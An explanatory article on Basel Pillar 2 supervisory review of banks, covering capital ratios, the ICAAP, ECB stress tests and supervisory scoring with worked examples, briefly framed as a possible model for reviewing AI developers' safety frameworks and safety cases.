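# Basel Pillar 2: supervisory review of banks' internal risk assessments, and its use as a model for overseeing AI developers

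## Bank capital, the three pillars and the origins of supervisory review

Pillar 2 is the part of the Basel framework, the international standard for regulating banks, that covers supervisory review. A bank assesses its own risks and works out how much capital (funding that absorbs losses) it needs to cover them. A supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, then reviews that assessment and can require more capital or better controls. The framework comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors that the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries established in 1975. The committee cannot make law, so its standards take effect only when a country or the European Union writes them into its own rules.

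Some AI developers now write similar documents. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. In both, as in a bank's assessment, the company that creates the risk also describes it. Whether regulators could review these documents the way supervisors review a bank's depends a good deal on how well the banking version has worked, and its record is mixed. In 2023 an expert group told the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, that banks' self-assessments were often biased. From its 2026 review cycle, the ECB no longer uses the results of these assessments directly to set capital requirements.

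### Capital, losses and the 8% minimum

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with money it owes to depositors and lenders. The rest is its capital, which belongs chiefly to shareholders, who either paid it in or left past profits in the business. Suppose a bank has €100 million of assets, €94 million of deposits and other borrowing, and €6 million of capital. If businesses default on €2 million of its loans and the bank recovers nothing, its assets fall to €98 million. It still owes €94 million, so its capital shrinks to €4 million and depositors lose nothing. If it lost €7 million instead, it would owe €1 million more than it owned, and depositors, lenders or taxpayers would have to bear the difference.

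Regulators want capital to rise with risk, so they multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. The weights below are simplified from the 1988 Basel Accord, the committee's first capital standard.

| Asset | Amount (€ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
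| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

Pillar 1 requires every bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which is €4.8 million for this bank. Its €6 million of capital gives it a ratio of 10%. After the €2 million loss, it has €4 million of capital against €58 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 6.9%. It can still repay everyone, but it has fallen below the minimum, so its supervisor can step in before its capital runs out.

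Some kinds of capital absorb losses better than others. *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour* (Ediz, Michael and Perraudin, 1998) describes Tier 1 as mainly shareholders' equity and retained earnings, and Tier 2 as chiefly subordinated debt, whose holders are repaid after other creditors. Regulators have since defined the highest-quality part of Tier 1 as Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of common shares and retained profits. Today's minimums are 4.5% of risk-weighted assets in CET1, 6% in Tier 1 and 8% in total. For the imaginary bank, that means €2.7 million, €3.6 million and €4.8 million.

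When the Basel Committee chose 8%, its members wanted to halt an erosion of capital standards and to stop differences between national rules from distorting competition, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. *Does macropru leak?*, a Bank of England working paper by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), adds that the committee set the ratios close to those that banks already had, so that banks could comply without raising significant new capital. Neither source links 8% to the losses that any particular bank might suffer.

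### Risks that the common formulas leave out

The calculation above uses only the size of each class of asset and its risk weight. Suppose the €40 million of mortgages pay a fixed 3% for twenty years, and market rates rise until the bank has to pay its depositors 4%. The bank now loses €400,000 a year on those mortgages even though every homeowner pays on time, and the risk weights do not change. Supervisors call the risk of such losses "interest rate risk in the banking book". The banking book is the loans and securities that a bank intends to keep rather than trade.

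Concentration is another gap. A total of €40 million in business loans to four hundred unrelated firms carries the same weight as €40 million lent to a single property developer, though the developer's bankruptcy could wipe out the bank. Weak controls are even harder to put into a formula. The committee later added a common charge for operational risk, which covers losses from things like error and fraud. But the Basel Committee's *Pillar 2 (Supervisory Review Process)* (2001), a consultation draft, conceded that the charge might not cover all of an institution's specific risks. A bank may also have a poor business model. If it earns too little on its lending to cover its costs, it can report a healthy capital ratio this year and still use up its capital over the next five. FSI's *Pillar 2 framework* (2019), a summary from the BIS's training institute, includes business model risk among the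 matters for supervisory review.

Refining the risk weights helps up to a point, and the committee has done so several times. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (July 2026) still refers to "inherent errors and uncertainties" in assigning them. The Bank backs up the risk-weighted requirement with a leverage ratio, which measures capital against assets without weighting them for risk.

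### From British trigger ratios to three pillars

British supervisors were dealing with such gaps bank by bank well before the Basel Committee took up the idea. Ediz and colleagues explain that the supervisors gave every bank a "trigger" ratio, which was its own minimum, and a somewhat higher "target" ratio. A bank that fell below its target came under pressure to rebuild its capital, and one that fell below its trigger faced harsher action and could eventually lose its licence. Supervisors set higher ratios for banks with risky loans and for banks whose control systems or managers they doubted.

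The Financial Services Authority (FSA) inherited this practice from the Bank of England and kept it under Pillar 2. Aiyar and colleagues found that the triggers averaged 10.8% of risk-weighted assets between 1998 and 2007 and ranged from 8% to 23%. The FSA notified each bank's board of changes by formal letter and kept the figures confidential, though economists later used them to study how capital requirements affect lending. Smaller banks and banks that concentrated their lending in one sector tended to have higher triggers, which is consistent with supervisors covering risks that the common formula left out. However, Aiyar and colleagues found almost no link between a change in a bank's condition over the preceding year and a change in its trigger. The triggers seem to have reflected a bank's lasting traits much more than its recent troubles.

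In the United States, supervisors acted because of securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. The 1988 rules treated most loans alike, so a bank could lower its capital requirement by selling its safer loans and keeping the riskier ones, and its capital ratio would look no worse. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded on 1 July 1999 with SR 99-18, a letter to its examiners titled *Assessing Capital Adequacy in Relation to Risk at Large Banking Organizations*. Examiners had traditionally judged the soundness of a bank's assets and then compared its capital with the legal minimum and with its peers' capital. The Federal Reserve now told them that simple ratios and rules of thumb "no longer suffice" at large and complex banks.

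The Federal Reserve told examiners to look at how the bank itself decided how much capital it needed. A sound process had to do four things:

- identify and measure all material risks;
- relate capital to the level of risk, with a cushion for errors in the measurement;
- state explicit goals for capital;
- check whether the bank was meeting its own goals.

The letter was guidance and created no new legal requirement. Most banks could build such a process over time, but the Federal Reserve expected those engaged in complex securitisation to have one immediately.

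Four weeks earlier, on 3 June 1999, the Basel Committee had proposed a replacement for the 1988 Accord. In the press release, *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* (1999), the committee's chairman, William McDonough, described three pillars. Pillar 1 would keep a common minimum capital requirement, with formulas that reflected actual risk more closely. Pillar 2 would add a review by supervisors of each bank's capital and internal assessment. Pillar 3, market discipline, would have banks disclose enough for investors and lenders to judge them and charge the riskier ones more. In the full proposal, *A New Capital Adequacy Framework*, the committee acknowledged that several countries already practised supervisory review in some form. The committee also drew on American work. Its 2001 draft contains the first three of the Federal Reserve's four elements almost unchanged, and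 one sentence on analytical techniques that matches SR 99-18 word for word.

*The evolution of the Pillar 2 framework for banks* (Bevilacqua, Cannata and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of Italy paper, explains why the Basel Committee started from the bank's own view of its risks. Banking is so complex, and risks differ so much between banks, that the first line of defence has to be the bank's own measurement and management of them. Rule-writers work with broad categories of asset, while the bank knows its own borrowers, contracts and computer systems, and knows about a new product before any regulator does. The committee also wrote in its 2001 draft that minimum requirements "will tend to lag market innovations".

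This is a strong argument against relying on formulas alone, but a weaker one for trusting the bank's answer. One reason is that banks in 1999 did not measure their risks nearly as well as the argument implies. The Federal Reserve had just reviewed several large institutions and found that even those with risk models had generally not built them into their overall judgement of capital. They relied heavily on what their peers held and on what they thought regulators and markets expected. Banks' better knowledge of their own risks was therefore partly something supervisors hoped to bring about, and the committee said openly that it wanted Pillar 2 to encourage better risk management.

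The other difficulty is that even a bank that knows its risks well may gain by understating them, because equity is a relatively expensive source of funding, as Aiyar and colleagues argue from a large body of research. Bevilacqua and colleagues accept that banks have this incentive, but think banks' own estimates are the only workable basis for a risk-based system. They want supervisors to challenge those estimates rigorously to prevent "opportunistic behaviours". Pillar 2 therefore relies on supervisors to catch self-serving estimates as well as honest mistakes.

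### The four principles

G10 governors and supervisors endorsed the finished framework, known as Basel II, in June 2004. Its third part, the Basel Committee's *The Second Pillar*, contains four principles of supervisory review. The version now in force, the Committee's *Four key principles* (2019), repeats them word for word.

Principle 1 requires a bank to have a process for assessing its overall capital in relation to its risks, and a strategy for maintaining that capital. Regulators call the process the internal capital adequacy assessment process, or ICAAP. Management must show that its capital targets are well founded, and must run stress tests, which estimate how severe events would affect the bank. The board of directors sets the bank's tolerance for risk. In its 1999 proposal, the committee listed the supervisor's power to demand extra capital first, but by 2001 it had moved the bank's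 own process to the top.

Under Principle 2, the supervisor reviews the bank's own assessment and acts if the result is unsatisfactory. The bank must let the supervisor inspect its methods and assumptions. The supervisor can visit the bank, study its reports off-site, question its managers and use the work of external auditors. To help establish whether the assessment is more than paperwork, supervisors should check how far the bank also uses its risk measures in running the business, for instance when it sets limits or judges a business line's performance. But they should not end up "functioning as bank management".

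Under Principle 3, supervisors should expect banks to operate above the minimum Pillar 1 ratios and should have the power to make them do so. The Basel Committee designed the minimum for a bank with good controls, diversified risks and a business that Pillar 1 covers well, and many banks do not fit that description. Even a bank that does needs a margin, because its ratio fluctuates in the normal course of business and new capital can be costly to raise quickly or in a bad market. If the imaginary bank held exactly €4.8 million, almost any loss would put it below the minimum.

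Under Principle 4, supervisors should intervene early, before capital falls below what the bank's risks require, and should require the bank to fix any shortfall quickly. In its 1999 proposal, the Basel Committee explained that speed matters because many deposits are short-term while a bank's loans run longer and are hard to sell, and because a bank in trouble has few ways of raising capital quickly. The supervisor can watch the bank more closely, restrict its dividends, demand a plan for restoring its capital or order it to raise more at once, and the bank has to carry out whatever the supervisor decides.

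More capital is only one possible remedy. The Basel Committee wrote in 2004 that capital should not be treated as "a substitute for addressing fundamentally inadequate control or risk management processes", and the sentence remains in the current framework, in *Importance of supervisory review* (2019). Issuing shares, for example, does not stop a bank's traders from concealing losses. The committee does allow extra capital as an interim measure, because new systems and controls take time to build, and supervisors can remove the increase once they have seen the improvements work. In practice, the extra capital has tended to receive more attention than the improvements. Bevilacqua and colleagues observe that people often equate Pillar 2 with capital add-ons, the bank-specific requirements on top of the common minimum, partly because add-ons are easier to report than other remedies.

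The four principles contain no formula for the size of an add-on and no required model of risk. The FSI calls Pillar 2 a "principles-based standard", meaning that it sets out what banks and supervisors must achieve and leaves the method largely to their judgement. This was partly because methods were changing fast. The Federal Reserve thought it "neither possible nor desirable" to prescribe the contents of an internal assessment in detail, and the Basel Committee wrote in 2001 that there was no single correct way to design one. It was also because countries gave their supervisors different legal powers, which the committee did not set out to harmonise. This flexibility makes supervisory review depend heavily on the people doing it. As early as 1999 the committee warned that it had "serious resource implications" for most supervisors, who might need more staff and more skilled ones.

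The EU adopted Basel II in 2006 through Directive 2006/48. Article 123 covered the bank's own assessment (the ICAAP), and Article 124 covered the supervisor's evaluation of the bank, which Europeans call the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP). Both articles gave only broad outlines, and national authorities had barely begun to put them into practice when the global financial crisis broke out.

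## The internal capital assessment: what a bank must work out and submit

Banks in the EU must now carry out their internal capital assessment, the ICAAP, under Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which replaced the 2006 directive. The ECB explained what it expects in its *Guide to the internal capital adequacy assessment process* (2018). The guide is not legally binding, as the ECB noted in its November 2018 press release, but supervisors have used it to assess banks since 1 January 2019.

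Before that, according to the ECB's answers to frequently asked questions, banks in some countries treated the ICAAP as the core of their risk management, while banks in others treated it as a report to write for the supervisor. The ECB wants the first approach and expects the board to see the results at least quarterly.

A second imaginary bank illustrates the steps. It has €600 million of capital, all CET1, and €4 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 15%.

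### Listing the risks and measuring them

The bank begins with a risk inventory, a list of everything that could cause it material losses. In its revised guide (July 2026), the ECB expects the bank to update this list at least once a year, and sooner if it launches a new product or expands a business. The bank should use its own categories rather than simply copy the regulator's. Most inventories will include credit risk, market risk, operational risk and interest rate risk in the banking book, and some will include less obvious risks, such as a shortfall in the staff pension fund.

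The bank has to list each risk before it counts anything it has done to reduce it. Suppose it has bought derivatives that pay out when interest rates rise. Interest rate risk still goes on the list, and the bank then assesses how well the derivatives work and whether they bring new risks, such as the failure of the firm on the other side of the contract. If hedged risks dropped off the list, nobody would have much reason to check the hedges. The board decides which risks are material and which of those need capital, and the bank must document why it holds no capital against the other material risks.

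Next, the bank estimates how much it could lose from each risk. The ECB distinguishes the expected loss, which is the average, from the unexpected loss, which is the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed that average. Capital is mainly for unexpected losses, because banks normally allow for expected ones in their accounts and in the interest they charge.

Suppose the imaginary bank has three material risks. Its loan records suggest that yearly credit losses vary around their average with a standard deviation of €97 million. If the losses follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, they will exceed the average by more than €300 million (3.09 standard deviations) in only one year in a thousand. Risk managers call this €300 million the bank's unexpected credit loss at the 99.9% confidence level. The same method gives €200 million for interest rate risk and €100 million for operational risk.

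No bank has a thousand years of records, so these figures depend heavily on the curve it assumes. Real credit losses tend to include more very bad years than a normal curve implies. The figures also depend on the data the bank chooses. The ECB describes a bank that measures the risk on its shares using data from years when stock markets moved smoothly, and so underestimates what a crash would cost. That bank can change its assumptions, or keep the model and hold extra capital.

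The ECB prescribes no particular method, but it does not want banks to use models they do not understand, including those bought from vendors. A bank may not leave out a risk because it lacks data, and should instead use expert judgement and choose a cautious figure. Someone other than the developers must also check each method, but the ECB accepts separate staff within the same unit.

### How assumptions change the total

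The three estimates add up to €600 million. But the bank is unlikely to suffer its one-in-a-thousand loss on all three risks in the same year, so it may argue that it needs less capital than the sum. Risk managers call this reduction a diversification effect. Its size depends on the correlation between the risks, which measures how closely losses move together. A correlation of 1 means the losses rise and fall in step, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so.

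If the losses follow normal curves and each pair of risks has the same correlation, ρ, the total is:

total = √(300² + 200² + 100² + 2ρ × (300×200 + 300×100 + 200×100))

With ρ at 0.5, this is the square root of 250,000, or €500 million. The bank can also choose a lower confidence level. At 99%, it prepares for the worst year in a hundred and multiplies each standard deviation by 2.33 instead of 3.09. The table shows the total, in millions of euros, under twelve combinations of assumptions.

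| Correlation between each pair of risks | 99.9% confidence | 99.5% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple addition) | 600 | 500 | 452 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 417 | 376 |
| 0.25 | 442 | 368 | 332 |
| 0 | 374 | 312 | 282 |

The total falls by more than half, from €600 million to €282 million, though the bank's loans have not changed. A competent analyst could defend each of the assumptions behind the fall, at least for some banks. An assessment can therefore favour the bank without anyone falsifying a number.

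The ECB tries to limit this freedom. It tells banks to be cautious about diversification between types of risk, and to report the total both before and after the reduction. It also warns them that supervisors will, as a matter of principle, ignore such diversification in their own review, so a supervisor would start from €600 million for this bank even if the bank reported €500 million. One reason for the caution is that correlations can rise sharply in a crisis, when the bank most needs its capital. Even adding the risks together can understate the possible loss. If a bank lends dollars to firms that earn euros, a fall in the euro can make the borrowers default, and the combined loss may exceed the sum of the bank's separate estimates for currency and credit risk.

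Confidence levels are harder to police. The ECB expects the ICAAP to be about as cautious overall as banks' internal models under Pillar 1, which use a 99.9% confidence level for credit risk. It judges the assumptions together, so a bank may use a lower confidence level if its other assumptions are strict enough. This is sensible because a single parameter shows little about how cautious a model is, but it means the supervisor has to understand the whole model before objecting to any part of it.

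The ICAAP is separate from those Pillar 1 models, though the two are easy to confuse. Under Pillar 1, a bank may, with its supervisor's permission, estimate how likely its borrowers are to default and put the estimates into a regulatory formula that produces its risk weights. Regulators fix the formula, including the correlations and the confidence level. In the ICAAP, the bank chooses all of these itself, needs no prior approval for its model, and must cover risks that Pillar 1 omits. The ECB asks for a document that reconciles the two sets of figures, showing how much of the gap comes from each cause, such as a different confidence level.

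### The economic and normative perspectives

Once the bank has added up its risks, it compares the total with its capital. The ECB expects it to do this from two perspectives. Under the economic perspective, the bank values its assets and liabilities at current economic value, whatever its accounts show, and checks whether the remaining capital would cover its estimated losses. Under the normative perspective, it projects its accounts and legal ratios at least three years ahead and checks whether it will keep meeting its requirements.

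The results can differ because accounts often record losses late. In the ECB's example, a bank's government bonds have "hidden losses" of €100 million, meaning they are worth €100 million less than its books show. This can easily happen when interest rates rise. If new bonds pay 3%, nobody will pay full price for an old one that pays 1%. But a bank that plans to hold the old bond until it matures can usually keep it in the accounts at roughly what it paid.

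Suppose the imaginary bank owns these bonds. Under the economic perspective, it deducts the whole €100 million, which leaves €500 million of what the ECB calls internal capital. If it adds up its risks without allowing for diversification, it needs €600 million, so it is €100 million short.

For the normative perspective, suppose the bank's binding minimum is 10%, made up of the common 8% and a Pillar 2 requirement (P2R), the binding add-on, of 2%. The bank projects a recession. Following the ECB's example, it expects €10 million of the hidden losses to reach its accounts in the first year and €20 million in the second. It also expects to lose another €90 million on loans over the two years and to break even in the third. In this projection, its capital falls to €480 million and weaker borrowers push its risk-weighted assets up to €4.2 billion. The resulting ratio of 11.4% is above the 10%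 minimum, so the bank passes.

The projection leaves out the other €70 million of hidden losses. If depositors withdrew their money and the bank had to sell the bonds, it would have to record that loss at once. The economic result is also open to dispute. With a correlation of 0.5, the bank's risks total €500 million, exactly what its internal capital covers, so it passes that test as well.

Conversely, a bank that plans to grow quickly may have enough capital to cover today's risks comfortably, yet see its capital ratio fall below the legal minimum two years later because its risk-weighted assets have grown faster than its capital. The ECB notes that neither perspective is consistently stricter, and wants banks to use findings from each in the other. For instance, a bank might calculate that a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce its economic value by €100 million. It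 should then estimate how much of this loss would reduce its profits each year, perhaps €15 million, €13 million and €10 million over three years, and include those amounts in its projections.

A bank must also decide what counts as internal capital. The ECB wants it to consist of funds that can absorb losses while the bank stays in business, which rules out Tier 2 debt. The ECB's *Clarification on ICAAPs and ILAAPs* (February 2025; ILAAPs are the parallel assessments of liquidity) adds that Additional Tier 1, a hybrid of debt and equity, usually fails this test too. Even a bank that counts only CET1 may overstate its internal capital, because CET1 is calculated from the accounts, which may omit losses like those on the bonds.

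### Capital plans, stress tests and the management buffer

The three-year projection above is a simplified capital plan. A real plan has a baseline scenario, which is what the bank expects to happen, and usually several adverse ones. The ECB wants the adverse scenarios to be plausible but as severe as a crisis in the markets that matter most to the bank. They should include an economic downturn at least as bad as official downside forecasts. If the bank assumes it would respond by raising capital or selling loans, it has to show the effect of each action and explain why it would be feasible in that scenario.

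These stress tests differ from the ones supervisors run. Every two years the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, leads a test in which all banks face the same scenario. The method sets caps and floors on some results and assumes that a bank's balance sheet does not change, which makes the banks easier to compare. But one scenario cannot test every bank's particular weakness. In the ICAAP a bank designs its own scenarios, so it can choose ones that test its weaknesses or ones that avoid them.

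A reverse stress test makes the second option harder. The bank starts from a bad outcome, such as falling below its binding minimum, and works back to the events that could cause it. The imaginary bank would look for events that could cost it €200 million, the difference between its €600 million of capital and the €400 million it must hold. The ECB expects banks to run a reverse stress test at least once a year. If a scenario is fairly likely, the bank may need to act on it immediately.

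The bank also decides how much capital it wants beyond what supervisors demand. On top of its binding 10%, the imaginary bank has 2.5% of buffers, which it may run down in bad times, and 1% of Pillar 2 guidance (P2G), the non-binding amount that its supervisor expects it to hold against a severe downturn. The total is 13.5%. Its managers might decide that they need 14.5% to keep investors willing to lend to it cheaply. The extra point they want is the management buffer, whereas the bank's headroom is the capital it actually has above 13.5%, in this case 1.5 points.

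In 2018 the ECB wrote that it expected banks to define such a buffer, though a footnote said that this created no new minimum and that a buffer of zero was possible in theory. The 2025 clarification was much more detailed, asking banks to document and justify the size of the buffer and describing six considerations that some of them used. One was what investors expect. Some pension funds buy only bonds rated at least A-, so a bank that wants their money needs enough capital to earn that rating. A bank could reasonably read all this as a requirement in practice.

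The ECB reversed its position in 2026. In a press release of 26 June, it said it would clarify that the buffer is the bank's own view of the capital it needs and "does not constitute a supervisory requirement". The July edition of the guide leaves the size to the bank and mostly replaces "is expected to" with "may", and the updated clarification omits the six considerations. The buffer was never legally binding, so the change mainly eases pressure on banks. Supervisors still review the bank's capital and use P2G to tell it how much they consider appropriate. PwC Deutschland's commentary *EZB überarbeitet ICAAP-Anforderungen* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how supervisors will treat a bank that sets little or no buffer.

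### What the board signs and the ECB receives

The bank sends its results to the team of supervisors responsible for it. Under the July 2026 update of the clarification, it must submit these documents on capital by 15 March each year:

- a capital adequacy statement;
- its latest capital plan;
- its figures for each risk, in its own categories;
- the reconciliation with Pillar 1;
- its financial and capital projections;
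- a reader's manual, which is an index to everything else and confirms that the package is complete.

Since the 2025 review cycle, banks have also sent in new or substantially revised internal documents, such as a description of a changed model, during the year, so that supervisors do not have to read everything each spring.

The capital adequacy statement is the only one of these that the board has to approve specifically for the submission. In about fifteen pages, it defines what the board considers adequate capital, gives the main figures from both perspectives, and summarises the stress tests and any planned action. It should also name the main weaknesses of the ICAAP. The ECB keeps the statement short so that every board member can be held accountable for it.

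The ECB prefers to receive the papers that managers already use, along with evidence that the assessment's results affected decisions on pay, loan pricing or dividends. It does not require a separate "ICAAP report", and it tells banks not to change or produce any figure just to fill in its template. The managers' papers are probably more candid than a report written for a supervisor, but a bank that knows the ECB will read them can write them with that in mind.

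### The 2026 reverse stress test

In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk at 110 banks, which gave it a rare chance to compare how banks do this part of the ICAAP. The test replaced the one each bank would otherwise have had to provide that year. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026) describes the method and results. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points (three percentage points). For the imaginary bank, that means a fall from 15% to 12%, or a loss of €120 million if its risk-weighted assets stay the same. The ECB set this threshold somewhat above the median fall of 225 to 250 basis points in EU banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the previous 15 to 20 years. Banks could not assume any new government support.

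The banks submitted a wide range of scenarios, including wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and interruptions to energy supplies. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In *Crisis?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, Pielichata (2026) reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. That is not necessarily a failing, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which might not be the most likely one. But it shows how much the result of such a test depends on which risks the bank chooses to examine.

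The ECB concluded that most banks had traced sensible links from political events to losses, but it found weaknesses at some. Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to reach 300 basis points. This could mean that they run few risks or that their models barely react when conditions worsen, and the size of the shock alone is not enough to tell which. In a few cases the models produced unexpected results, such as loan losses falling under stress. Other banks used scenarios with no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble, or assumed they could keep expanding through the crisis.

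Liquidity was another weak area. Banks that lose a lot of capital often lose funding as well, because depositors and lenders become alarmed. Yet several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity after losing three points of capital. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress, fell only from 186% to 163%, far above the 100% minimum.

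Each bank's planned response looked plausible on its own, but 59% of the banks intended to suspend or cut dividends, 40% to sell portfolios or other assets, and 22% to raise new capital. If dozens of banks offer loans for sale in the same crisis, they will get poor prices, and investors who have just lost their dividends may not want to buy new shares. An individual bank cannot easily allow for this because it does not know what the others are planning, whereas the ECB had all 110 plans and could see where they would conflict.

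## How supervisors review and score a bank

The ICAAP is only part of the evidence for the yearly supervisory review (SREP). At the end of 2024, the ECB directly supervised 114 banking groups, which held almost 82% of bank assets in the participating countries (Bobeică and Oprică, *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, ECB working paper, May 2026). Each bank has its own joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates.

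### Evidence, dialogue and decision

The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) lists the evidence that a team uses. Every bank regularly reports figures on its accounts and capital in a common format. The team also reads the ICAAP, board papers, internal audit reports, whistle-blower reports and the findings of on-site inspectors. It looks at stress tests and credit ratings, and compares the bank with others in a similar business. The comparison helps because one bank's estimate is hard to judge alone. If a bank expects much smaller losses on its mortgages than similar lenders do, the team can ask whether its loans are safer or its model produces lower estimates for the same risk.

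The review starts from figures for the end of the previous year, but the team also considers later events. Between June and mid-July, the team meets the bank's board to explain the draft results. The bank has a legal right to comment before the ECB decides. The Supervisory Board, which runs the ECB's banking supervision, then proposes a complete draft decision. The Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, adopts it by not objecting.

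The supervisor must give reasons for its decision, which applies to the following year. The 2025 review, for example, set requirements for 2026 using mainly figures from the end of 2024. Those figures were almost two years old by late 2026, so the team has good reason to look at forecasts and stress tests as well.

A decision can set requirements for capital and liquidity. It can also restrict part of the bank's business, make dividends subject to approval or require more frequent reports. If a bank's risk is low and stable and the ECB has no new requirements for it, the ECB may send a simpler letter instead, and the old requirements stay in force.

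### Four scores and their average

The team scores four elements: the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, its capital, and its liquidity. A score of 1 means low risk and 4 means high risk. The team can add a plus or minus to a 2 or a 3, so a 2+ is slightly better than a 2.

The scores for individual risks, such as credit risk, feed into the capital score. For the imaginary bank with €600 million of capital, the supervisory team first gathers data and decides which risks are material. A computer then calculates a starting score for credit risk from indicators such as the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, using the same thresholds for every bank. The ECB calculates these indicators from regulatory reports because banks' internal figures are hard to compare. Using regulatory reports also prevents the bank from improving its starting score by choosing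 a lower correlation or confidence level in its ICAAP.

Suppose the starting score is 2. The team then finds that the bank has lent heavily to property developers who are still paying but may struggle to refinance their debts. The team worsens the score to 3.

The team separately scores the bank's controls over credit risk. A control score of 2, or "adequate", leaves the risk score unchanged. Strong controls allow the team to improve the risk score, and weak or inadequate controls allow it to worsen the score. Here the team finds the controls weak but thinks a 3 already reflects the danger, so credit risk stays at 3. After weighing the other risks, the ICAAP and the bank's capital plan, the team also gives the whole capital element a 3.

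| Element | Main question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Can the bank earn enough, both over the next year and through a full economic cycle? | 2 |
| Governance and risk management | Do the board, risk managers and auditors keep risks under control? | 2 |
| Capital | Does the bank have enough capital for its risks, and does it plan well? | 3 |
| Liquidity | Could the bank meet its payments if funding became scarce? | 1 |
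| Simple average | | 2 |

The average is (2 + 2 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2, which is the starting point for the overall score. But an average lets a good score in one element cancel a bad one in another. This bank's ample liquidity offsets its weak capital score, although holding cash does not make its property loans any safer. Risks can also make each other worse, for example if news of bad loans prompts depositors to withdraw their money.

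The team can therefore change the result within limits, a practice the ECB calls constrained judgement. It may improve a score by one notch or worsen it by two, and it must record its reasons. From a starting score of 2, the team could choose any score from 1 to 4. Suppose it chooses 3 because it considers the property lending decisive.

On a four-grade scale, the limits rule out only four of the sixteen possible pairs of starting and final scores: 1 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 1 and 4 to 2. Bobeică and Oprică take the rule from a 2015 ECB document, which was written for whole grades. The 2025 methodology mentions a "pre-defined range" but does not give its width. Much of the constraint must come from the written reasons and from the ECB's checks on whether its teams treat similar banks alike.

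### How much of the score is judgement

Supervisors keep most scores confidential, so outsiders have rarely been able to study how they use this freedom. Bobeică and Oprică had access to the ECB's data for the nine yearly reviews from 2016 to 2024. They subtracted the simple average of the four element scores from each bank's final score and treated the difference as the supervisors' judgement.

When a bank's overall score improved, changes in the calculated average accounted for 59% of the improvement and changes in judgement for 41%. When the score worsened, the average accounted for 53% and judgement for 47%. These figures leave out the 2020 review, which the ECB simplified because of the pandemic. They also understate the role of judgement, because judgement also affects the element scores that go into the average. In the example, the team had moved credit risk from 2 to 3 before anyone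 calculated the average.

The paper then estimates how judgement tends to change when one score gets worse and the others stay the same. The main estimate uses 474 year-to-year changes at 99 banks. The table combines the results with each element's weight of 0.25 in the average. A positive number means a worse overall score.

| Score that worsens by one full grade | Change in the calculated average | Typical change in judgement | Combined effect |
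|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Governance | +0.25 | −0.08 | +0.17 |
| Capital | +0.25 | −0.09 | +0.16 |
| Liquidity | +0.25 | −0.18 | +0.07 |
| Credit risk | none directly | +0.11 | +0.11 |

If the imaginary bank's liquidity score went from 1 to 2, its average would rise from 2 to 2.25, but supervisors would typically offset 0.18 of that increase. They partly offset changes in all four elements, so final scores fluctuate less than calculated ones. Some of this smoothing may be little more than rounding, since the average can move by a quarter of a grade but the final score must be one of the permitted grades. The authors think liquidity counted for so little partly because central banks had kept banks well supplied with cash for most of the period. If so, the low weight may not suit a period when cash is scarce.

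Credit risk already affects the average through the capital score, yet supervisors tend to count it again when they set the overall score. From 2021 to 2024 they did this mainly when downgrading a bank. The paper suggests that supervisors did not want improvements elsewhere to hide a deterioration in lending. Governance has also gained weight, since supervisors offset 0.15 of a one-grade change in the governance score in the earlier reviews but only 0.07 from 2021.

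These shared patterns, together with the economic and financial data in the model, explain only about 20% to 30% of the changes in judgement. The rest is specific to the bank, or at least does not fit a simple common pattern. The teams may know their banks well and respond to details that no indicator captures, or different teams may score the same bank differently. The study cannot separate these two explanations, and it concludes that the size of the unexplained share confirms the need for a second group of supervisors to check the teams' work.

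The study also cannot show whether the judgements were right. That would require comparing the calculated and final scores with what later happened to the banks, such as large losses or a rescue, to see which gave the better warning. Smoothing the scores could avoid needless trouble when a dip in profits is temporary, but it could also delay action when the dip is the start of a real decline. The evidence does establish that judgement plays a large part in the European system and that the formula is far from deciding the outcome.

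### Repairs as well as capital

The score helps the ECB decide how much extra capital to require, but capital does not fix weak controls, so supervisors also require banks to correct their weaknesses. These requirements, called qualitative measures, are meant to make a loss less likely or to ensure that the bank notices the danger sooner. In its 2025 review, the ECB used these measures to address poor monitoring of credit risk, the composition of boards, weak stress testing in the ICAAP and inadequate plans for keeping computer systems running.

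The imaginary bank's supervisor might require it to have developers' properties revalued every year and to report late payments to the board. An extra capital requirement would be much easier to check than these, because capital appears as a number in the bank's regular reports. A bank can write a good lending procedure without changing how it lends, so supervisors have to look at what the staff do.

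*Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ECB gets banks to fix weaknesses. The ECB calls a weakness a "finding" and the action it asks the bank to take a "measure". Supervisors follow up until the bank has solved the problem. If the bank is too slow, they may make the request binding or move to enforcement.

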